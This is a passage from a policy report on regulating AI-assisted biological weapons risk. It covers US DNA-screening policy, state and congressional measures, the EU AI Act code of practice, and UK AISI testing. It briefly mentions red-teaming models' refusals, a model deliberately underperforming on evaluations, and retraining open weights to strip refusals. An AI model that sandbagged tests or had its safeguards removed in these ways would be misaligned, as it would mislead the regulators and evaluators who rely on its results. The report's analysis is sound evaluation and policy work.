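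The order defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities alone. A model that could design dangerous proteins would not qualify if it were poor at finding software flaws. The most capable general-purpose models are often strong in both fields, so officials may still see many of the models that matter for biology. They may also build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which include biological and chemical risks. However, the order provides no obvious way to cover specialised design tools.

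This order could give the government better information than the 2023 order did from developers that take part. Biden required companies to report the results of their own tests, whereas officials with access to a model can test it themselves. But a company with something to hide can decline to take part. The order also says, as Taft notes, that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so officials cannot use it to block a release.

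### The state laws

State laws in California and New York partly replace the rescinded federal requirements. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026 to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from 1 January 2027, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

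These laws go further than Biden's order by requiring large developers to assess the risk of weapons and publish how they do so. But neither law requires a company to announce a training run in advance or sets a lower threshold for biological models. Evo 2, for example, is not a general-purpose model and used far less compute than SB 53's threshold, either of which excludes it from that law. The laws may also change, because in December 2025 Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

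### Executive Order 14292

On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. Its main subject was "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that give a pathogen harmful new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. It also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework.

The goal hardly changed. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, in a response to the order, EBRC (2025), quotes its call for screening that is "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". OSTP had used the same three adjectives when it announced the 2024 framework. EBRC strongly supported the passage. What the new order added was a set of penalties, which agencies were to write into the terms of their research grants and contracts:

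- An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding immediately.
- It can be barred from federal life sciences grants for up to five years.
- A violation by one researcher can count against the whole institution.
- Compliance counts as "material" to the government's decision to pay, for the purposes of the False Claims Act.

The last item concerns the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes false claims for public money. A falsehood counts only if it is material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. A university that promised to buy screened DNA and knowingly bought unscreened DNA might argue that the government would have paid the grant anyway. The wording in the grant makes that argument harder but does not rule it out. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that labelling a condition of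 payment in this way does not automatically make it material.

### Fifteen months without a replacement

The deadline passed in early August 2025 without a new framework. Trump had told officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework but had not cancelled it, and it was unclear what researchers and suppliers should do in the meantime. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, kept the framework on its website with a notice that agencies would revise or replace it.

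People outside the administration disagreed about whether the framework still applied. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, said in *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* that the administration had "nixed" it. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, treated it as still in effect in October 2026 and warned suppliers about the stricter rules due on the 13th. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) noted that more than 400 days had passed since the order and asked OSTP whether it had revised or replaced the framework.

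Ram's interpretation fits the official notice better, since an agency would have little reason to keep posting a framework that no longer existed. But whether the framework was still in force made little practical difference, because it had no penalty for a false declaration and agencies had been told to replace it. A supplier that ignored it in 2026 risked little beyond losing careful customers. If the framework was still in force, its second stage lasted 23 days before the White House replaced it.

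The delay was probably hardest on companies that were trying to comply. They had to decide whether to pay for finer screening or for new controls in their machines without knowing whether the next framework would require the same measures.

### How the 2026 policy works

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026. Like the 2024 framework, it uses federally funded customers to influence suppliers, but it adds outside checks at each step.

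According to NTI's summary of the main requirements, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a NIST-verified screener. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, the period the government had recommended in 2010.

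NIST therefore now has much more to do. The 2024 framework let suppliers choose their own software, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's compliance guide, *Providers* (2025), told them to apply NIST standards "where available". Under the new policy, NIST writes the standards and maintains the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also red-team screeners and suppliers.

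A single official list would remove many of the disagreements over definitions that NIST's test set revealed. NIST could also require every verified screener to install an update like the one that followed the Microsoft study. But a weakness in the common algorithm could affect every screener that uses it. Much depends on how often NIST updates the algorithm and whether it includes AI-designed sequences in its tests, which NTI wants Congress to require.

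The 2024 framework used 50 nucleotides as the size of the screening window, whereas in NTI's account of the new policy, 50 nucleotides is the minimum length of an order that must be screened. A program could screen a 1,000-nucleotide order with a window of 50 or 200 nucleotides, and the results might differ considerably. NIST's standards will presumably settle how small a window a verified screener must use.

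The rules for benchtop synthesizers have changed more. Under the old framework, each machine would have had to screen sequences before making them, starting in October 2026. The new policy requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. This moves the decision from the manufacturer's own software to a screener that NIST has tested. Machines may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified.

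Verified screeners will now report flagged orders directly to the federal authorities, and suppliers will report concerns they could not resolve. This makes it harder for a company to keep quiet about a suspicious order, but it may also send the authorities many reports about legitimate scientists. NIST is to standardise the timing and procedure for reporting.

The table compares the two measures.

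| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy (NSTM-6) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Researchers spending federal life sciences money | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding |
| Proof that a supplier complies | The supplier's own declaration | Certification as an Adherent Supplier |
| Screening software | Chosen by the supplier | Verified by NIST |
| Who identifies sequences of concern | Suppliers, using official lists and, from October 2026, their own judgement | NIST, through a list and an algorithm |
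| Length | Window of 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Outside testing | None required | Red-teaming by NIST |
| Reports of suspicious orders | From suppliers | From screeners directly, and from suppliers when they cannot resolve a concern |
| Records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturer checks the buyer; machine screens from October 2026 | Machine refuses any job a verified screener has not authorised |
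| Penalties | None for a false declaration | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, False Claims Act |
| Start | April 2025 | In phases, with full force in October 2027 |

Like the policy it replaced, the new policy places no duty on developers of design tools. But careless suppliers, and universities that use them, could now face consequences.

### What the critics say

Biosecurity experts responded fairly warmly to the policy, with reservations. Phie Jacobs reported their reactions in *Science*, and 王 (2026) summarised them for Chinese readers in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy because it would make DNA harder to misuse.

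Esvelt also thought some of the key wording was vague, and he objected to the minimum length for screening. Orders below 50 nucleotides need no screening, and a customer can split purchases among several companies. The Action Plan's proposal for suppliers to share information might have helped, but NTI does not mention this in its account of the new policy. NIST could perhaps reduce the problem if several screeners report the same customer, but their reports would not cover unscreened orders.

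His other main concern was that the policy covered only federally funded researchers. He hoped it would lead companies to screen orders from all their customers, which would make things harder for a skilled person acting alone. NTI doubts it will do so everywhere. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy says agencies should encourage its use for all orders, but gives them no means of making this happen.

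Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States, which matters because so much of the industry is elsewhere. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 percent, though this is a share of companies rather than of DNA sold. Mehta and Hopkins think conditions on access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty, but that incentive is weak for companies that do not want American university customers.

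Gronvall was also worried about synthesizers that laboratories already own. The policy's rules for synthesizers cover only new machines, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old models. Her broader objection was that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. She considers screening necessary but only one tool, and would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for a pandemic, whether natural or deliberate. These measures would still help if screening failed, but they cannot prevent an attack, so the case for both screening and preparedness is strong.

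The most immediate danger may be that NIST cannot finish its work in time. The policy comes into force in phases over 340 days, which gives the agency until about 11 October 2027 to write standards, build the official list and verify enough screeners to serve the market. Endy said the money for this was uncertain, and according to NTI, the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If few screeners are ready by the deadline, universities will have few certified suppliers, and officials will have to decide whether to delay the rules or disrupt research. Esvelt also expects the policy to add a great deal of work for university biosafety officers.

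### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can extend the duty to suppliers and buyers who receive no federal money. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, is backing it. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. It would also create a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, and have the government review its existing biosecurity powers and begin to close the gaps.

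A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House. It is probably the bill from Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk describes as narrower but does not identify by number. Neither bill had become law when NTI reviewed them on 12 November 2026. Both will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

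NTI wants the two sets of sponsors to agree on a single bill and pass it early in the next Congress. It would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers. Commerce would have one year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. The bill would keep the 2026 policy's verified screeners but legally require them for the whole market.

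The proposal has unusually broad support. The large DNA companies want a law, and in June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined many biosecurity experts in an open letter calling for mandatory screening. ChinaTalk observes that screening places little burden on AI development because it falls mainly on DNA suppliers. The AI companies therefore give up little by supporting it, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

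Mehta and Hopkins see a rare combination of industry support and bipartisan agreement on national security. They still list congressional gridlock among the obstacles, and they warn of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to shape the rules in their own interest. They suggest, among other measures, using federal purchasing rules and building up a market of independent screening firms. The 2026 policy may encourage such a market, because small suppliers could use a verified screener instead of developing their own screening.

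California has considered imposing similar requirements within the state through Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, gives the state credit but prefers a national law, because different rules in each state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

### Research done entirely on a computer

Executive Order 14292 also called for a new federal policy on dangerous research, which could in principle have covered the scientists who build biological design tools. The existing policy, from May 2024, required universities and funders to review certain experiments on dangerous pathogens and toxins. It encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee purely computational research that might produce a model capable of directly enabling the design of a pandemic pathogen or a new toxin.

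The replacement came out in July 2026, about ten months after its deadline, and is far stricter about laboratory work. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over the policy, lists seven kinds of research that the government will no longer fund. They include work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system, the recreation of extinct pathogens, and research on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. An independent board, rather than the funding agency, will now assess doubtful projects. The policy also appears to cover all pathogens, while its predecessor covered only some.

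Like screening DNA by function, this wider scope can include unlisted dangers, but scientists have to predict whether their work will be covered. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice.

Like its predecessor, the policy does not restrict most purely computational work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports a call to monitor the risks from AI, which is much weaker than a requirement to submit models for review. The Trump administration has reasons for restraint. A computer model cannot escape from a laboratory and infect anyone, and the administration is also trying to speed up science with AI through its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025.

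A virologist who seeks federal money to make a virus better at evading immunity will now be refused, but a computer scientist with a similar grant probably doesn't need to ask the new board before training and publishing a model that predicts which mutations would have that effect. Someone who uses the model's predictions may face no binding check until they order the DNA, and then only if the supplier screens orders.

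## How does the European Union's code of practice treat chemical, biological and nuclear risks?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce the risk that their models help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes in detail how to meet this duty. Most biological design tools appear to fall outside both the duty and the code, because the Act's duties on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models.

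### What the AI Act requires

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They bind a model's "provider", wherever it is based. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and customers. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further safety duties.

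The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as models improve. The risk must be able to spread widely and must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The definition does not mention weapons, but recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, cites CBRN risks and lower barriers to weapons development.

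The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the general threshold in the 2023 American order. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate the figure before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if the model will exceed the threshold. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not that planned safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties.

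The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the safety duties in Article 55. Providers must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties are much more demanding than the reporting that the 2023 American order required.

The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and research on a model before its release. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The military exemption depends on how a system is used, so the Act still covers a chatbot sold to the public even if an army also buys it. The exemption for scientific research is also narrow. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, considers that this exemption does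 not cover the largest version of the protein model ESM3, which has commercial uses.

A university that publishes a model may fall outside the Act for a different reason. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if they are free, and an academic release may not count as commercial activity.

### How the code words the risk

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), dated 10 July 2025, applies only to models with systemic risk. It names four risks that signatories must always consider: CBRN weapons, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory may conclude that its model poses little CBRN risk only after completing the full assessment.

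The CBRN entry covers both attacks and accidents. It includes making the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" of weapons or dangerous materials significantly easier for malicious people, and significantly increasing the harm they could do. The entry is broader than the example in the 2023 American order, which mentioned only help for non-experts. Under the code, a model that helped a skilled biologist design a worse pathogen would fall under the entry even if it were useless to a beginner.

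### One model, from plan to release

Suppose a company that has signed the code plans to train a large language model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sell access to it in Europe. It notifies the Commission before training starts. It then has four weeks to confirm a safety and security framework, a document that explains how it will assess risks and which safeguards it will add as the model becomes more capable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five working days.

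The company next has to write scenarios in which its model could contribute to harm, such as a beginner asking the chatbot for advice or a trained biologist using it to operate a protein design program. For each scenario, it describes the steps leading from the model to the harm, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

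The code tells companies to consider other software that people may connect to the model, which makes the biologist's scenario relevant. If customers will use the chatbot with a design program, the company has to test the chatbot with comparable tools. The code can address some of the danger from a design tool that the Act itself does not cover, but only when someone uses the tool through a covered chatbot.

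The tests could include written questions, practical tasks, attempts to defeat the safeguards, or uplift studies. Testers must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and they need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Under the code, 20 working days is enough time for most risks, which seems short for a laboratory study of uplift but reasonable for computer-based tests.

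Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company that searches early and finds no suitable evaluator can go without, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company can also skip outside tests if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model can serve as the comparison if it was on the market before the code was published, the company knows it well, and the company has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore skip outside tests of a new model by comparing it with one that outside evaluators never tested.

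After release, the company must also give independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. It cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days, though it can ask for a longer delay if the findings would help an attacker.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For CBRN risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. Suppose it chooses three:

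1. The model adds little to what people can find in textbooks.
2. The model noticeably helps people with some biology training.
3. The model helps specialists design something worse than any natural agent.

The tests put the model in the second tier when its safeguards are off. The company must then show that the risk is acceptable with the safeguards on, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If it cannot show this, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

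The code lists possible safeguards without requiring any particular one. They include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering questions and answers, training the model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users at first. The safeguards a company chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them and suit the way it plans to release the model. These requirements make it difficult to release our imagined model openly, because anyone with the weights could retrain it to remove its refusals.

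If the company keeps the weights private, it must protect them from theft. At a minimum, its defences must be designed to stop insiders and a criminal group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also address "other expected threat actors", which for a leading developer would almost certainly include foreign intelligence services, though the code does not name them. The measures include encrypting the weights, recording where every copy is, and checking the backgrounds of staff with access. A company need not follow these security rules for a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

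### Reports to the AI Office

By the time the company releases the model, it must send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions it would no longer do so. The report includes the test results, with at least five random examples from each relevant evaluation, and compares the risks with and without safeguards. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. The company must normally update the reports for its most capable models every six months.

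The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the company can start selling the model. This makes release faster, but officials may have little time to notice a poor assessment. If the company has published the model's weights, they may notice too late to recall it.

If something goes wrong after release, the deadline for a first report depends on what happened:

| Incident involving the model | Time to report after learning of the model's role |
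|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or certain breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

These deadlines would probably not apply if police arrested someone who had used the chatbot to plan an attack but had not harmed anyone. The code would treat that as a near miss, and the company might have to update its Model Report. Near misses are probably the most useful warnings for CBRN weapons because successful attacks are so rare, so a firm deadline for reporting them would have been valuable.

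### Why most biological design tools fall outside

Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk. The Act defines general-purpose models as displaying "significant generality" and performing a wide range of tasks well, but it does not define generality. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

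The table applies the numbers to the imagined chatbot and to three biological models.

| | ESM3, largest version | ESM3, open version | Evo 2 | Imagined chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^24 | About 6.5 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Above 10^23 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generates language, images or video | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Above 10^25 | No | No | No | Yes |

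Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) write in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that even the smallest ESM3 model passes the compute part of the test. But the figure they give for it, 1.07 × 10^24 operations, appears to be for the largest version. The open version, which anyone can download, has 1.4 billion parameters. With the 771 billion training tokens they cite, the usual formula gives 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9), or about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, roughly one-fifteenth of the threshold. The open version therefore seems to fail both parts of the test.

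The guidelines also give examples of out-of-scope models, including one trained only to play chess and one trained only to model "weather patterns or physical systems". A protein model resembles the second example. However, the Commission would exclude the model in that example because it performs a narrow set of tasks, and whether protein design is narrow is debatable. In its database of biological AI, Epoch AI puts ESM3 and Evo 2 in the same "general-purpose" category as leading language models.

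### Could the Commission designate one anyway?

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the type of input and output, and gives biological sequences as an example. This suggests that lawmakers expected some models that work with DNA or proteins to qualify, but the Commission would first have to find that such a model was general-purpose.

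Hopkins proposes two ways to take that first step. One is for the Commission to interpret "language" to include the sequences of letters that represent proteins and DNA. The guidelines partly support this reading, because they count computer code as text, so the language need not be one that people speak. But they justify the language test by the ability of language models to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it is hard to argue that a protein model communicates.

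Hopkins's other argument is more convincing. Under the guidelines, a model that fails the test may still, "exceptionally", be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. ESM3 can predict a protein's structure, propose a sequence for a given structure, and design new proteins. Hopkins adds that people can combine narrow biological tools, using one to design a genome and another to predict how harmful it would be, so a tool may have more uses than it appears to have on its own.

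The Commission could therefore designate a biological model, but it would have to make two contestable decisions and might then have to defend them in court. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. Hopkins would prefer the Commission to issue new guidance for all such models rather than decide on one model at a time, since a developer who thinks its model is out of scope is unlikely to ask for a decision. The Commission could do this without amending the Act, because the guidelines are not binding and it has promised to review them, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

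It is less clear how much safety this would add. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 might make four of them easier. They admit that these judgements are subjective and cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real danger, but they argue that small improvements at several steps can add up. For example, an attacker with a 50 percent chance of completing each of seven independent steps would have about a 0.8 percent chance of completing them all. Raising the chance to 60 percent at four of the steps would double the overall chance to about 1.6 percent. However, nobody has measured whether ESM3 helps an attacker by anything like that much.

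Extending the rules could also slow useful research. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the research exemption would still protect academic work. This is more reassuring for universities than for a small company that develops a protein model to find new drugs. The code allows smaller companies to write shorter reports, but they would still have to test and secure the model.

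### Who signed, and what signing means

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains all of the code's provisions on CBRN weapons. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

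A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act. It can show compliance with Article 55 in other ways, but it must explain to the AI Office why its own measures are adequate. The Commission suggests comparing them with the code point by point, and warns that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing does not prove compliance, but the Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments under the code, and it may reduce fines for those that carried out the code's measures.

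The Commission gave signatories some leeway in the first year. If a company had not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it catch up. That leeway ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. It can now:

- demand information from a provider;
- test a model itself;
- require safeguards, or have a model withdrawn from the market;
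- fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them. No American agency has comparable powers over AI models.

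### Criticism from industry and from safety researchers

Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act requires. A company can decline to sign and comply with the Act in another way, but the Commission suggests that non-signatories measure themselves against the code, so its details are likely to become the normal standard for everyone. This is a good reason to keep the code close to the Act, though it does not show that the measures on weapons are excessive.

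The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticised the Act for relying on compute thresholds, which it considers a departure from the principle that rules should not favour particular technologies. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure but regards it as the most suitable one for now, partly because companies can easily estimate it. For biology, the language requirement is a more serious departure from that principle, because it excludes a large protein model whatever its abilities. With the compute threshold, a developer can at least tell how far its model is from the limit.

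Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* argues that the Act treats "systemic risk" as a settled term although experts still dispute it. The code avoids much of this problem for CBRN weapons by naming them as a risk that every signatory must assess. The dispute matters more for risks the code does not name.

The code's main safety weakness is probably that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could get the same test results and reach opposite conclusions, and the one with the looser standard could release its model first. Fixed legal limits would prevent this, but experts do not yet agree on which test results are too dangerous. The code at least makes each company commit to measurable risk tiers and explain them to the AI Office, which can compare companies and challenge a weak standard. Whether the office does so will depend largely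 on having enough staff who understand both AI and weapons.

### The proposed rules on DNA orders

The AI Act does not regulate what someone makes from an AI-generated design. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), proposed on 16 December 2025, would address part of this gap. It mainly aims to make European biotechnology more competitive, for example by speeding up clinical trials, but it also contains rules against misuse. The Commission justifies these rules on economic as well as security grounds. Some member states have no rules on screening synthetic DNA and others have different ones, which, it argues, raises costs and puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage.

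According to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the proposed act would impose screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesizers. An annex lists the technologies and synthetic sequences that would be controlled. Unlike the duties in the American policy of November 2026, these would not depend on whether a customer receives public research money.

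The proposal would also create an Advisory Group on Biosecurity to monitor new risks, including those from AI models used in biology. The group would have an explicit reason to watch models like ESM3, although monitoring is much weaker than the duties in Article 55.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's lawmakers on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, welcomed the rules and also recommended licensing the people who may receive dangerous products, much as governments control the chemicals used to make illegal drugs (EESC, 2026). Suppliers would then not have to investigate each customer from scratch. Licensing would also add paperwork for legitimate laboratories, and a licence holder could still misuse an order.

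The proposal needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. In April 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed it as a proposal. According to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* (2026), the Council agreed on a negotiating position around mid-2026, but only on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs. The rules on DNA orders are in the separate regulation, so that agreement did not bring them into force.

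### What screening might cost and save

RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three ways to expand screening over ten years. It defines net benefit as the value of the harm avoided, including deaths, illness and agricultural losses, minus the costs to suppliers, customers and research.

| Approach | How it would work | Average net benefit per year |
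|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Guidance or a code of conduct | €193 million |
| Conditional | A condition of EU research funding and procurement | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory | An EU-wide law, as in the Biotech Act | €4.6 billion |

RAND Europe estimates that mandatory screening would avoid €6 of losses for every €1 it costs. If that ratio uses the same costs as the table, the policy would cost about €900 million a year and avoid losses of about €5.5 billion. The costs include "research loss", the value of legitimate research that screening delays, changes, prevents or drives abroad.

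The mandatory approach does much better because partial screening leaves an attacker other suppliers to try. RAND Europe's model allows for determined people getting around an EU law by trying repeatedly or ordering from outside the EU. Most of the modelled benefit comes from stopping opportunists and making determined people try more often. The conditional approach closely resembles current American policy, so the comparison also supports the argument for extending screening to private buyers in the United States.

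Some of RAND Europe's cost estimates may be too high. It assumes that checking the customer behind each flagged order costs €100, while some companies report spending about $20 on a customer check. The benefits are much harder to estimate, because they depend on how often rare biological disasters would happen and how many of them screening would prevent. RAND Europe acknowledges that its results are sensitive to assumptions about how well screening works, how many companies comply and how much delayed research is worth. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder concerned with biosecurity, partly funded the study, though RAND says its funders do not influence its findings.

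The ranking of the three approaches is therefore more reliable than the amounts. RAND Europe found that mandatory screening would do more harm than good only if far more research left the EU than it expects. That seems unlikely because synthetic DNA is a small part of most research budgets. RAND Europe estimates that the net benefit to the EU would rise by about half if other countries adopted similar rules.

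## What has the United Kingdom done?

The United Kingdom tests leading AI models for their ability to help people make chemical and biological weapons, but no British law requires a developer to hand over a model or to act on the results. The government's guidance on screening DNA orders is also voluntary. In 2026 ministers considered making screening compulsory and promised to legislate on AI "wherever necessary", but by early December they had neither made screening compulsory nor legislated on AI.

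### The Biological Security Strategy and the Bletchley summit

The government published its Biological Security Strategy in June 2023. The strategy covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and aims to make the country resilient to all of them by 2030. It also commits the government to preventing the misuse of engineering biology (designing and making products from living systems). That commitment led to the 2024 guidance on DNA orders.

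By 2025 the government had appointed a lead minister for biosecurity and set up an expert unit to support the work, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*. The Council on Strategic Risks, an American research group, called the strategy an important step but wanted sustained attention to carrying it out. Homeland Security Newswire's news digest *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* quotes the group describing the approach as "deterrence by denial", the idea that people are less likely to attempt an attack if they expect it to fail.

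In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The countries that attended signed a declaration naming biotechnology as one of the fields in which advanced AI might cause serious harm. The declaration created no legal duties. The government also launched the AI Safety Institute that month, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 to emphasise threats such as weapons and cyberattacks.

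### How the institute tests models

AISI has no legal right to see a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It routinely tests advanced models before their public release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. In 2026, for example, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

The institute has more staff and money than most bodies of its kind. Narayan (2026), speaking as AI minister in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said it had over a hundred technical experts. The institute's American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges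 more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Tests for chemical and biological risk include written questions, which show whether a model can answer as a specialist would, and practical exercises, which show whether it can plan an experiment or work out why one failed. A high score on either is a good reason to run an uplift study, which gives the best evidence of danger but is slow and expensive. Testers also try to get around the model's refusals, because a capable model with strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker one with none.

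In December 2025, AISI published its first annual Frontier Trends Report, on what AI models can do. According to the government's July 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, the government plans a second report that will look further at biology, and expects it to inform policy on the risks of combining AI with biology.

### What happens when a model does badly

AISI cannot stop a developer from launching a model. If the institute finds, a week before launch, that a model gives a beginner useful help with making a toxin, it can tell the developer, suggest better safeguards and warn ministers. The developer may then fix the problem, or dispute the finding and launch on time. By contrast, the European Commission could have the same model withdrawn from the EU market.

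British ministers can also put political pressure on developers. In October 2026, Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A company would probably hesitate to ignore such a public warning, especially one about weapons. But ignoring it carries no penalty, and ministers may be reluctant to publish details that could help an attacker.

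### A request from Washington

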